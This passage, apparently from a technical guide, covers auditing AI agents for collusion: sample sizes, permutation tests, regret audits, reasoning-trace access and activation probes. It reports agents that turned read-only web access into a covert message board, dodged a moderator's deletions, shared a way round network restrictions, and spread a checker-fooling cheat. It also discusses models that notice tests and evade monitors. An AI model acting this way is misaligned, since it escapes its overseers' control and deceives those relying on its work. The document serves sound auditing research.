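| 2 days later | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| 3 days later | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| 4 days later | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the others can see agent 42's quote and ignore the cut, something else is probably holding prices up, such as the steel shortage. Ordinary competitors might match the cut briefly. A deeper cut that outlasts agent 42's own, followed by a return to the old price, is much more suspicious.

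The company should have a script quote the lower price on agent 42's behalf. If the company instead let agent 42 choose a price and then changed it, the agent might notice the mismatch and tell the others. The test is also of little use against the purchasing agents that agree to overpay, because their arrangement doesn't depend on sellers punishing one another.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends mostly on how rare the behaviour is and how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with contact, a standard approximation for the number of runs in each condition is:

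n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the experiment detects a real difference of this size four times in five. For rates of 5% and 10%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430.

| Rate without contact | Rate with contact | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 74% | About 40 |
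| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

Vaid's usual sample of 84 agents was large enough to detect the large effects in that study. With a baseline of 5%, however, 84 runs per condition can reliably detect only a rise to about 19% or more. Wang and colleagues calculate that an agent that causes no harm in 15 runs could still have a true harm rate as high as about 20%, and that 30 clean runs lower this limit only to 11%.

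Comparing average prices can take fewer runs than counting rare events. The number of replays needed for each version is n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the result across replays and δ is the difference to detect. If the company wants to detect a two-point effect of the folder and the average price rise has a standard deviation of three points, it needs 2 × 7.84 × 9/4, or about 35 replays of each version.

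A replay of all 500 agents counts as one run, not 500, because agents that influence one another don't provide independent evidence. Vaid's largest experiment had 9,167 agents but only 12 networks. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in tightly clustered ones, and Vaid warns that the design had little power to detect that difference.

For small teams, the company can multiply the number of agents by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the team size and ρ is the correlation between teammates' outcomes. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 430 agents per condition become about 1,200, or 120 teams.

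Cost will usually decide which design the company uses. At 5 million tokens per agent per day and an assumed price of $1 per million, one replay of a five-day week costs $12,500, and 70 replays cost $875,000. Restarting agents 860 times for one decision each, at 50,000 tokens per restart, costs $43. The company could use restarts to find out which notes changed agents' decisions, and pay for full replays only if it needs to know how much the notes moved the whole market.

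### Random outputs and changed conditions

Outputs vary even when nothing has changed, so the company should compare many replays that include the folder with many that don't, rather than one replay with the real week. The replays with the folder also help check the simulation. If prices rose by 6% in reality but rise by only 2% on average when the company replays the week unchanged, the simulation is missing something important.

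The two versions should run side by side, in random order. If all the runs with the folder finish on Monday and the provider changes something on Tuesday, the change will look like an effect of the folder. Laurmaa's rate with no reversals was 33% in the earlier series and 44% in the main experiment, which shows how much rates can drift between series. Comparing the 74% in the main experiment with the earlier baseline would have given an effect of 41 points instead of 30.

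Some changes are unavoidable. The provider may have retired the model, and simulated customers may accept prices that real ones would refuse. If these changes affect both versions equally, the comparison can still show whether the folder matters in the simulation, but the size of the effect may be different in the real market. The company could repeat the comparison with tougher and more lenient customers. If the folder adds roughly two points each time, the result probably doesn't depend on how the company simulated them.

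### Agents that suspect a test

A more serious threat is that agents may realise the run is an experiment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their restart experiments because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

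An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can push the results in either direction. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes adding one line to a task to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative.

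OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study that found the reverse, with models respecting warnings more often in real use than in a comparable test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models wrote that they were being tested, but they also wrote this in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

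The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. Models that correctly guessed it concerned warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input. The researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

A counterfactual run is most misleading when agents suspect a test more often in one version than in the other. Suppose the price notes in the folder have no effect, and agents break the price limit in 10% of runs when they don't suspect a test and never when they do. If 20% of agents are suspicious when the folder looks normal, the breach rate is 8%. If 60% are suspicious when the folder is empty, the rate is 4%. The notes would then appear to double the breach rate. Replacing the notes with photo captions would be less conspicuous than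 emptying the folder.

If agents suspect a test equally often in both versions and behave well when they do, a real effect will usually look smaller. Suppose the true rates are 10% without the notes and 40% with them. If half of the agents in each version suspect a test and behave perfectly, the company will see 5% and 20%, and the difference will shrink from 30 points to 15.

The company should therefore record how often agents mention a test in each version, although an agent may suspect one without writing it down. It can also rerun both versions with an added line saying that this is a test. If the folder's effect stays the same, suspicion is less of a concern. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this kind of consistency "evaluation invariance" and complains that Anthropic has reported how often Mythos 5.2 seemed aware of tests, but little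 about how much that awareness changed its behaviour.

A deployer can make counterfactual runs more realistic by drawing on its own records. But OpenAI warns that models are getting better at noticing inconsistent tool replies and obstacles that look designed to test them, and Infobae notes that this affects even simulations built from real conversations. For example, a simulated customer that forgets last week's price could reveal that the run is a simulation. A scenario that convinced one model may also look artificial to the next, so the deployer has to repeat its realism checks whenever its agents change version.

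## Testing the logs for coordination

Counterfactual runs are expensive, so the hypothetical company should first test the logs it already has. It can test for contact by checking whether different agents' actions fall close together more often than expected by chance, and test outcomes by checking whether each agent priced as a competitor would. Both tests raise false alarms, which can easily outnumber the real cases when there are 500 agents.

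### A permutation test on eight edits

To say that something happened more often than it would by chance, an auditor needs a null model, a statistical description of how the log would look if the agents acted independently. A permutation test builds one by shuffling the agents' names in the log.

Suppose agents 117 and 42 edited four files in the photograph folder on Monday:

| File | First edit | Second edit |
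|---|---|---|
| Steel | 117 at 09:14 | 42 at 09:20 |
| Copper | 42 at 10:02 | 117 at 10:11 |
| Zinc | 117 at 11:30 | 42 at 11:48 |
| Tin | 42 at 14:05 | 117 at 14:09 |

The two agents seem to be answering each other. The test checks this as follows:

1. Hide the agents' names and list the candidate pairs, here any two edits to the same file within an hour. There are four.
2. Reveal the names and count the pairs that involve two different agents. All four do.
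3. Shuffle the eight names among the eight edits, leaving the files and times alone, and count again. Repeat this many times.
4. Work out how often a shuffled log has at least as many cross-agent pairs as the real one.

This log is small enough to list every result. There are 70 ways to arrange four 117s and four 42s:

| Cross-agent pairs | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 48 |
| 0 | 6 |

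So 16 of the 70 arrangements, or 23%, match the real log. Statisticians call this share the p-value. A p-value this high means the apparent conversation is weak evidence of coordination. If the agents had kept up the pattern over ten files, only 1,024 of 184,756 arrangements, or 0.6%, would match it.

Larger logs have too many arrangements to list, so analysts use a random selection:

p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)

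Here N is the number of shuffles, and b is the number of shuffles whose count equals or exceeds the real log's count. Adding 1 to both N and b treats the real log as one of the possible arrangements. With 2,000 shuffles, p cannot fall below 1/2,001, however strong the pattern is.

A low p-value shows that the agents' names and the pattern of edits are connected, but not that the agents colluded. If the company required a second agent to check every file, the log would show perfect alternation even if the agents weren't colluding.

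### Eighteen thousand posts on a German wiki

Murtuza ran this kind of test on the records of a real case, a German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. The Nightingale Collective had made the case public on 4 September 2026 in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on collusion.wiki. The group found about 18,000 posts by agents on the 25-year-old site, which people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade.

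The agents had limited time to look up facts on the web. A task usually had five questions. An agent might get more than 15 minutes for the first question and then a long break, but only about a minute for each later question. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that shared its answers could save another agent the whole search. The agents were supposed to only read the internet, but they found a way to use their read access to write to it.

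The dates below come from collusion.wiki and from the weblog of the programmer Simon Willison.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents try to edit a different public wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting lists of links on the German wiki |
| 2 June | A volunteer moderator notices and begins deleting their pages |
| 16 June | Agents begin messaging one another in large numbers, and make about 13,000 edits in a week |
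| 19 June | Agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order, and make backups with names that start with ZZZ |
| 21 June | People at OpenAI first visit the wiki |
| 22 June | The agents stop |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits |

The agents also shared a way round their network restrictions. Fourteen minutes after one agent posted it, another reported that it had worked.

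The investigators had no access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to work out whose agents these were. Many of the agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. The tool that OpenAI's models use to fetch web pages usually requested the edited page within minutes of an edit. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

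The public record contains the agents' posts but not their reasoning traces. The wiki reliably kept only edits of more than 64 characters, so short replies may be missing. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that the group had found several other sites where agents had posted messages and shared data. A test of the wiki's log therefore covers only part of what the agents said to one another in public.

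### 2,286,667 pairs out of 2,286,667

The investigators had mostly used quotes from the agents to show that they coordinated. Murtuza wanted to measure how much the agents coordinated, using the 14,591 page revisions in the public data. Murtuza first looked for different agents editing the same page at about the same time. This test gave a p-value of 0.0005, apparently strong evidence of coordination.

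The result was an error. All 2,286,667 candidate pairs the program had listed were cross-agent, because Murtuza had reused code written for drawing a network of agents, which kept a pair only if two different agents had made the edits. The real log therefore had the highest possible score. With over two million pairs, shuffling the names almost always gives at least one pair the same name twice, so every shuffled log scored lower. With b = 0 and N = 2,000, the formula gives 1/2,001, or 0.0005. The p-value reflected only the number of shuffles, and 20,000 shuffles would have made it about ten times smaller.

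The same mistake can make an ordinary log look like strong evidence of collusion. Suppose agents 117 and 42 make 40 edits each across 40 files, with two edits per file, and 20 of the 40 pairs of edits are cross-agent. Chance predicts almost exactly that number. If an analyst drops the other 20 pairs before shuffling, all 20 remaining pairs are cross-agent, and fewer than one shuffle in 700,000 will match that.

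Murtuza noticed the error only because the two totals were identical. If the filter had let a few same-agent pairs through, the result would have been nearly as wrong and much harder to spot. A good check is to shuffle the names in a log and then run the whole program on it, including the step that selects pairs. If the program still finds coordination, it has an error.

The corrected test chose its pairs by edits to the same page within 24 hours, without using the names. It excluded eight general pages that almost every visitor edits, as well as agents with fewer than five edits.

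| | First test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pairs | 2,286,667 | 27,162 |
| Cross-agent pairs | 2,286,667 (100%) | 24,052 (88.55%) |
| p-value | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Apparent finding | Different agents edit together more than chance predicts | The same agent edits repeatedly more than chance predicts |

The corrected p-value is again the lowest possible, here 2/2,001, because the minimum doubles when a test looks for unusually low counts as well as unusually high ones. But the effect is in the opposite direction, as a share of 88.55% is unusually low. With 606 agents, two randomly chosen edits nearly always have different authors. If each agent had made the same number of edits, shuffled logs would average about 99.85%. The effect was in the same direction when Murtuza tried three other minimum numbers of edits per agent.

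### Why the messages did not show up

In the same data, Murtuza counted 4,320 revisions that carried messages between agents, 31.6% of those examined. An early search for words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33, because the agents used their own vocabulary. They wrote "relay", "cohort" and "R3" (the third question), and signed off with their names. Murtuza checked 132 of the matches, and each contained at least one of the more reliable terms. This suggests that false matches are few, though a relay term can appear in a post that nobody used. The check does not show how many messages the search missed.

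Both findings can be true because they measure different things. The 4,320 counts what agents wrote, whereas the test is based on who edited which page and when. An agent that posts a long list of links in four edits creates six same-agent pairs. Auditors most want to find agents that read an answer on a page and go back to their tasks, but this kind of contact creates no pairs. The wiki's visitor records show 380,901 requests in June from the addresses of OpenAI's page-fetching tool, but these addresses don't identify the reader because many agents share them.

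The test also had little power to detect coordination. If chance alone makes 99.85% of the 27,162 pairs cross-agent, coordination could add only about 40 more. The agents' editing sessions lowered the number of cross-agent pairs by about 3,000. The 24-hour window weakened the test further because it treated an edit made 20 hours later the same as a reply made within the minute that agents had to answer a question.

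Leaving out the eight general pages probably removed some of the clearest contact between agents, since those pages included the wiki's front page, where 342 agents made 2,327 revisions. But including them would have raised the number of pairs to 556,513, and the front page would have dominated the result. Murtuza sensibly kept these pages in the message count but left them out of the test.

A better null model would preserve each agent's editing sessions. Murtuza suggests the Quadratic Assignment Procedure, which puts the links between agents in a table and shuffles whole agents instead of single edits. The invented company could also shift each agent's entire history by a random number of weeks, keeping the day of the week and the time of day. Each agent would still work in its usual bursts, but any timing that depended on another agent would disappear. The company could then count how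 often one agent's edit follows another's within five minutes in the real log, and compare that with the counts in the shifted logs.

The company should also measure the test's power before relying on a negative result. It can add invented exchanges between agents to a copy of the log, starting with ten and adding more until the test detects them. If the test misses 200 planted exchanges, a negative result on the real log is only weak evidence that the agents did not coordinate.

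### Events that nobody could link

The wiki's data includes "probe" events, but none of them has a recorded page, wiki, revision or actor, so Murtuza could not link them to any agent or page. The analysis therefore reports probing in 0.00% of revisions, a figure that can't be used to tell whether agents probed the site.

Other gaps could be repaired. At first, none of the 5,217 deletions matched any revision, because a page named "--help" in one file was named "dse/--help" in another. After correcting the names, Murtuza matched 3,969 of them. The repaired data also showed that 53 agents had recreated pages that the moderator had deleted, whereas an earlier version of the analysis had reported none. A deployer that records every event with the same fields as its message log, and uses the same page names throughout, avoids this work.

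Even well-linked events need a suitable null model. Murtuza found that pages received fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷, and concluded that deletion more often suppressed activity than provoked it. But most of the activity took place between 16 June and 22 June, the day all the agents stopped. For a page deleted on 19 June, the week after includes about four days when no agent was posting. Moderators also tend to delete pages that have just been busy. A fairer comparison would use similar pages that the moderator did not delete on the same day.

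### Testing prices instead of contact

Agents that collude by watching each other's prices leave no messages to count. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing the prices themselves in such cases. They consider a seller non-collusive if its prices are roughly its best response to the market, including its rivals' current prices. Cartel prices don't meet this standard, because each seller could earn more in the short term by undercutting the others. The test measures this missed profit, called regret.

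In their example, one seller pays 10 cents per unit and its rival pays 20. Customers value each product at anything from nothing to a dollar. The competitive prices are about 50 and 55 cents. Suppose the sellers instead charge 60 and 65. The model's demand formula gives the first seller these options while its rival stays at 65:

| First seller's price | Customers who buy from it | Profit per customer if a unit costs 10 cents | Profit per customer if a unit costs 30 cents |
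|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 43.9% | 17.6 cents | 8.8 cents |
| 55 cents | 38.9% | 17.5 cents | 9.7 cents |
| 60 cents | 33.9% | 16.9 cents | 10.2 cents |
| 65 cents | 28.9% | 15.9 cents | 10.1 cents |

The seller's real cost is 10 cents, so it gives up about 0.6 cents of profit per customer by charging 60 cents instead of 50. A seller that does this round after round is not competing properly.

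Over T rounds, the measure is:

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the price in round t, and uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example charging 50 whenever the seller charged 60. This version is called calibrated regret. A competitive seller's regret should shrink towards zero as the seller learns.

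The rule σ matters because comparing the seller with the best single price can miss collusion. Suppose the first seller can recognise customers who value both products at 50 cents or less. It charges them 30 cents and everyone else 66, the same as its rival. No single price would earn it more, because it would lose the gain from charging the two groups differently. But it could earn more by lowering the 66 to 60 and keeping the 30, and calibrated regret detects this.

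### What the regret audit needs

For each round, the auditor needs the price the seller charged, how much it sold, and the probability that its algorithm would choose each possible price. The probabilities are necessary because the log does not show how much would have sold at other prices. If an algorithm picks 50 cents in 5% of rounds, the auditor multiplies the sales in those rounds by 20 to estimate demand at 50 cents across all rounds.

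The original audit requires the algorithm to try every price occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. The refined audit treats a price the seller never tries as if it would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller does try. This is the most it could have sold, because demand does not rise with price. Missing data therefore counts against the seller. The auditor then picks the plausible cost that makes the seller's regret lowest, adds a margin for error to that regret, and passes the seller if the total is at most twice a chosen limit, r.

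The amount of data is a serious obstacle. With k price levels, a highest price of p̄, a smallest probability of π and an error rate of α, the following number of rounds is enough:

T ≥ 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kp̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

For ten price levels, a smallest probability of 5%, an error rate of 5% and a limit of 5% of the highest price, the formula gives about 290 million rounds. If the invented company's agents made 100,000 quotes a day and the auditor treated them all as one seller, collecting that many rounds would take eight years. A limit strict enough to catch the 0.6 cents in the example would require more than 250 times as many. The formula gives enough rounds for the worst case, so fewer may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues accept that their method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

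Language-model agents pose a further problem, because an agent that sets a price of 412 does not normally record how likely it was to choose 405 instead. The refined audit can estimate these probabilities from the prices charged over a period if the seller's behaviour changes slowly, but an agent may change its behaviour immediately after reading a note in a shared folder.

### What a pass shows

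A seller that passes has charged prices that make sense for some plausible cost and some plausible beliefs about demand, but it may still have been in contact with its rivals. The result also applies only to the period in the log, so an algorithm that tosses a coin to decide whether to collude passes if the coin comes up "compete".

A failure does not prove collusion either, since an agent that is bad at pricing also misses profits. Hartline and colleagues reply that good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain, so a law could reasonably require them. That argument is fair for specialised software, but a language model that negotiates by email was not designed to minimise regret, so many agents that are not colluding might fail.

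The best-documented reason a seller passes wrongly is that the tester doesn't know its costs. As the last column of the table shows, if the first seller's cost were 30 cents, its best price would be 60 cents and its regret would be zero. Hartline and colleagues simulated two simple learning programs over a million rounds, and the programs mostly settled on prices of 60 and 65 cents. At the true cost of 10 cents, the first seller's estimated regret was about 1.2 cents, including losses from trying out other prices. At an assumed cost of 30 cents, it was about 0.3 cents, so the seller would have passed a test with a limit of 0.6 cents. This is a bigger problem for a regulator than for the invented company, which knows what its own goods cost and can log the cost figure each agent received.

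*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) raises a different objection by showing that two sellers' prices can end up above the competitive level even when one of them uses an algorithm with no calibrated regret. The second seller just picks from a fixed set of high prices, and the first does well by responding to them. Hartline and colleagues answer that the second seller would fail the audit, because the two sellers cannot both have vanishing regret at such prices. The audit therefore protects a market only if somebody audits every seller in it. The invented company can audit its own selling agents, but even if they all pass, the outside firms they compete with may not be pricing fairly.

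*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) argues that a price log records only one path through an algorithm's possible behaviour. Its method is to freeze two pricing algorithms and work out what each would charge after every possible pair of prices. In a game with three prices, there are nine such pairs. When the algorithms compete, all nine lead straight to the low price. In typical collusive cases, most lead first to a round of low prices that punishes whoever undercut, and then back to the high price. Across 1,800 pairs of trained algorithms, measures of this detour through low prices had correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with how collusive the profits were. The method misses cartels that punish undercutting forever. It also needs a complete list of the situations an algorithm could face, which doesn't exist for an agent that reads emails.

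### Agents that never needed to talk

Both the price tests and the contact tests work poorly when agents share a model. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers an auction with two bidders, each equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 100. If they bid independently, the winning bid averages 67. If they always bid the same amount, it averages 50, and the seller loses a quarter of its income. But each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases, so no test of one agent's prices can distinguish the two cases, however much data the auditor has. In the paper's simulations, regret audits could not distinguish them either, though the paper does not prove that this always holds.

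An auditor can see this kind of link by comparing agents in pairs. Xu and colleagues gave 20 language models three different prompts each and had them bid in simulated auctions without communicating. The researchers controlled for everything the bidders knew about the goods and found a correlation of 0.053 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078) between bids from two copies of the same model, and almost zero between bids from different models.

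A correlation of 0.053 is too small to cost a seller much, but with enough data, the usual test, which assumes independence, would flag nearly every pair of the invented company's agents because they all run on one model. Correlations can be far larger in real markets. In 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, ordinary pairs of bidders were so correlated that a test with 5% false alarms would need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how the researchers cleaned the data. More data would not lower that threshold. The company should therefore compare a suspect pair with other pairs of its agents that run on the same model, do similar work and have no known contact.

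### Most flags are wrong

Suppose the invented company tests every pair of its 500 agents for prices that move together. There are 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs, of which 10 are really colluding. The test detects 80% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

- 80% of 10 colluding pairs is 8 correct flags.
- 0.1% of 124,740 innocent pairs is about 125 false flags.

Only 8 of the 133 flags, or 6%, are correct. If the flagged pairs were scattered at random, they would involve about 200 agents, so the company would have reason to suspect 40% of its agents.

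A stricter test helps only up to a point. To keep the chance of even one false flag in the whole company below 5%, the standard correction requires a p-value below 0.05/124,750, or about 0.0000004. A permutation test would need about 2.5 million shuffles per pair to produce a value that low, and at that threshold it would miss many real cases.

Suppose the company checks the 133 flagged pairs against a second kind of record, its log of who read what. It keeps a pair only if one agent opened the other's note in the hour before changing its price. This check keeps 80% of colluding pairs and 1% of innocent ones.

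| Invented example | Colluding pairs flagged | Innocent pairs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price test | 8 | 125 | 6% |
| Price test, if it wrongly flags 1% instead of 0.1% | 8 | 1,247 | 0.6% |
| Price test and reading log, with unrelated errors | 6.4 | 1.2 | 84% |
| Price test and reading log, with half of the false flags sharing a cause | 6.4 | 63 | 9% |

The improvement from 6% to 84% depends on the two records producing false flags for different reasons. If a steel shortage makes agents raise their prices and also sends them to the folder for the latest product details, one event produces both signs of collusion. In the last row, this happens to half of the falsely flagged pairs, and the second record adds almost nothing. Running two tests on the same price log would help even less. Before combining records, the company can run both tests on weeks when it has no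 reason to suspect collusion and see whether they flag the same pairs.

Flagged pairs may also share agents. Ten colluding pairs could be a ring of just five agents, since five agents make ten pairs. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting each pair, it would flag every pair in about five groups of three agents from the ring. Among 500 innocent agents with unrelated false alarms, such a group would appear only about once in 50 tests. The company should look at these groups first, but check whether their agents all trade in steel, because a shared customer or product can also produce a cluster.

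Competition authorities use statistical tests in a similar way. Idowu and colleagues describe electricity regulators that routinely screen bids for signs such as unusually similar prices, then investigate the cases that stand out. For the invented company, a flag is a reason to read two agents' transcripts. If it uses AI analysts to read them, it also has to allow for the kinds of mistakes that Wijk and colleagues reported.

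## What can be observed in production and what needs an experiment

When a statistical test flags two of the invented company's agents, the auditor next reads their records. The records available depend on who the auditor is. The company can see its own folders and prices, but if it uses a hosted model, it usually cannot read the model's full reasoning. The model's provider can read that reasoning but probably doesn't know what steel cost that week.

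### Who can obtain which evidence

| Evidence | Deployer using a hosted model | Deployer running open weights | Provider | Outside investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Yes, on channels it knows about | Yes, on channels it knows about | Only those that appear in calls to its model | Public posts, and whatever others share |
| Actions | Yes | Yes | Tool calls, often without their effects | Traces on public systems or victims' systems |
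| Outcomes, such as prices | Yes, for its own business | Yes, for its own business | Rarely | Public ones |
| Reasoning traces | Usually a summary at most | Full text | Full text | Only by agreement |
| Activations | No | Yes | Yes | Only by agreement, unless the weights are open |
| Labels showing who colluded | From planted tests | From planted tests | From planted tests | From planted tests |
| Results of interventions | Yes, on channels, tasks and instructions | Yes, and on the model itself | On the model, but rarely on a deployer's channels | In its own simulations, or by agreement |

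Access varies most among outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues read full reasoning traces because OpenAI let them, whereas the Nightingale Collective had only what agents had posted on a public wiki. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about their models' reasoning. They note that developers gave METR raw reasoning traces for a pilot risk assessment, and that Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access for a specific purpose. Such access requires the developer's consent, so a developer may refuse it to investigators it doesn't want.

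### What full logs of messages and actions allow

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that shows how much an auditor can reconstruct from messages, actions and outcomes. In the experiment, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems and submitted proofs to an automated checker. They could post on a public board, send private messages, read accepted proofs in a shared library and report faults through a feedback system.

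The agents' instructions forbade cheating, but one agent found a way to make the checker accept false proofs. Other agents saw its accepted proofs in the library, copied the method into their own notes and passed it on in private messages. The cheat spread in about 27 minutes. The agents had solved 37 problems correctly before the cheat appeared, and they used it on the other 34.

The researchers could also trace which agents resisted the cheating. About 9% of the agents cheated, and another 5% joined them after first following the rules. About 24% objected, and 62% remained unaware of the cheating. One agent found the false proofs after losing a difficult problem to them. It warned others privately, filed bug reports and stopped working until somebody fixed the flaw. Another confirmed the flaw by testing it, then warned everyone on the public board.

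In the outcomes alone, all 71 problems appear solved. The submitted proofs reveal the cheats, but they could also make the agent that tested the weakness in order to report it look guilty. Auditors can use the messages to tell that agent from the cheats, but searching them by keyword could be misleading. If every cheat and every objector mentioned the method, 24 of the 38 agents that such a search found would be objectors.

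The logs are weaker evidence of why the agents cheated. The researchers suspect competition, because the first accepted proof closed a problem to the other agents, and some agents that began honestly changed their minds after watching false proofs succeed. But every agent worked under that rule, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment without closing solved problems to find out how much competition mattered.

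Nobody watched the feedback system in real time, and the agents that objected could not remove a false proof. The invented company could use such reports better by sending them straight to a staff member. An agent's complaint about its colleagues is evidence that is easy to collect, and an auditor can check it against the logs.

### Reasoning: full text, a summary or nothing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer ordinary customers summaries of their closed models' reasoning, and on recent models customers have to ask for them.

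Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns the raw text of a model's reasoning. A customer can choose either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models return the empty field by default, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models return a summary by default when their reasoning is on. A company that moved its agents from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 without changing this setting would therefore stop receiving readable reasoning but still pay for the hidden text.

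OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning, sends a summary only on request and may first require the customer to verify its organisation. It does report how many tokens the model used for reasoning. If agent 42 normally uses 500 tokens on a quote but used 4,000 just after opening the photograph folder, the auditor would know which step to examine, but not what the agent was thinking about. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries that developers have to switch on.

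A deployer can't request summaries of the model's reasoning for last month's work, so it has to choose the setting before anything goes wrong. It should also keep the encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic returns with each response and OpenAI can return on request. Customers can't read these copies, but they can send them back so that the model can continue where it left off. In a serious investigation, the provider might agree to decrypt them, although neither company promises this in its documentation.

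Deployers that run open weights can record everything the model writes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that its open-weight models put their reasoning in a separate part of the output, and tells developers to drop old reasoning from the model's input after a final answer. A deployer that saves only the latest input will lose that earlier reasoning, so it should store each output as the model produces it.

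Summaries of an agent's reasoning can help show that something happened, but they are poor evidence that it didn't. Suppose agent 42 reasons, "117's note says 88 took 412. I'll quote 412 and leave the folder out of my report." The summary might read, "The agent considered past prices and chose a competitive quote." That would be accurate, but an auditor wouldn't learn from it that agent 42 used 117's note or planned to leave the folder out of its report.

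The company could ask agents to justify every quote in writing, which would give it claims to check. But a justification written for the company may differ from the model's reasoning. Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer.

### How far to trust the full text

Even a full reasoning trace may not show what drove an agent's decision. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this can happen, and each needs its own test:

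- The model settles on an answer and then writes a plausible justification. To check for this, a tester adds something to the input that changes the answer, and sees whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model needs to write the text to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the calculation. The tester alters the reasoning and sees whether the answer changes as the words suggest it should.
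- The model hides information in its choice of words. The tester rewords the text while keeping its apparent meaning, and sees whether performance drops.

The invented company can run the first test with a price note. If agent 42 quotes 412 when it has read the note and 405 when it hasn't, but its reasoning never mentions the note, the company knows it can't rely on that reasoning to show what influenced a quote. Summaries of the reasoning make this test harder to interpret, because the summariser may have left out a mention of the note.

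Reasoning traces are also becoming less reliable. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" with GPT-6 Astra, which can do far more without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning remained readable and informative. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

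An agent that can control what appears in its reasoning is especially hard to audit for hidden aims. OpenAI found this ability substantially greater in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1, while Google DeepMind found no increase in Argon after controlling for reasoning length. OpenAI concludes in its safety overview that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This evidence comes mostly from tests that told the model to evade the monitors, so it is much weaker evidence of what the model tends to do than of what it can do. Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, and OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning.

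*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that accurate reasoning and detectable misconduct are different properties. An agent might honestly write "use R3 from the relay", and a monitor that doesn't know the agents' vocabulary would see nothing wrong. Reasoning that misdescribes a model's calculations could still contain words that reliably indicate misconduct. The paper therefore recommends that anyone who makes a claim about reasoning state which property they tested, what form of the reasoning they saw and how the evidence supports the claim. For the invented company, others could assess the finding "We read provider-written summaries for 80 agents and found no mention of shared prices", but not the claim "The agents had no intention of colluding".

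### NARCBench and the use of activations

Activations could reveal collusion that agents never put into words. Rose and colleagues built the NARCBench benchmark to test this on four open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-20B.

In the main task, four agents form a committee and vote on a choice between two options. The 50 scenarios cover 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. In half of the runs, the researchers tell two agents to steer the vote and let them confer privately first. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for the direction in the activations that best separates colluders from honest agents. A new agent's score is:

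s = z · d

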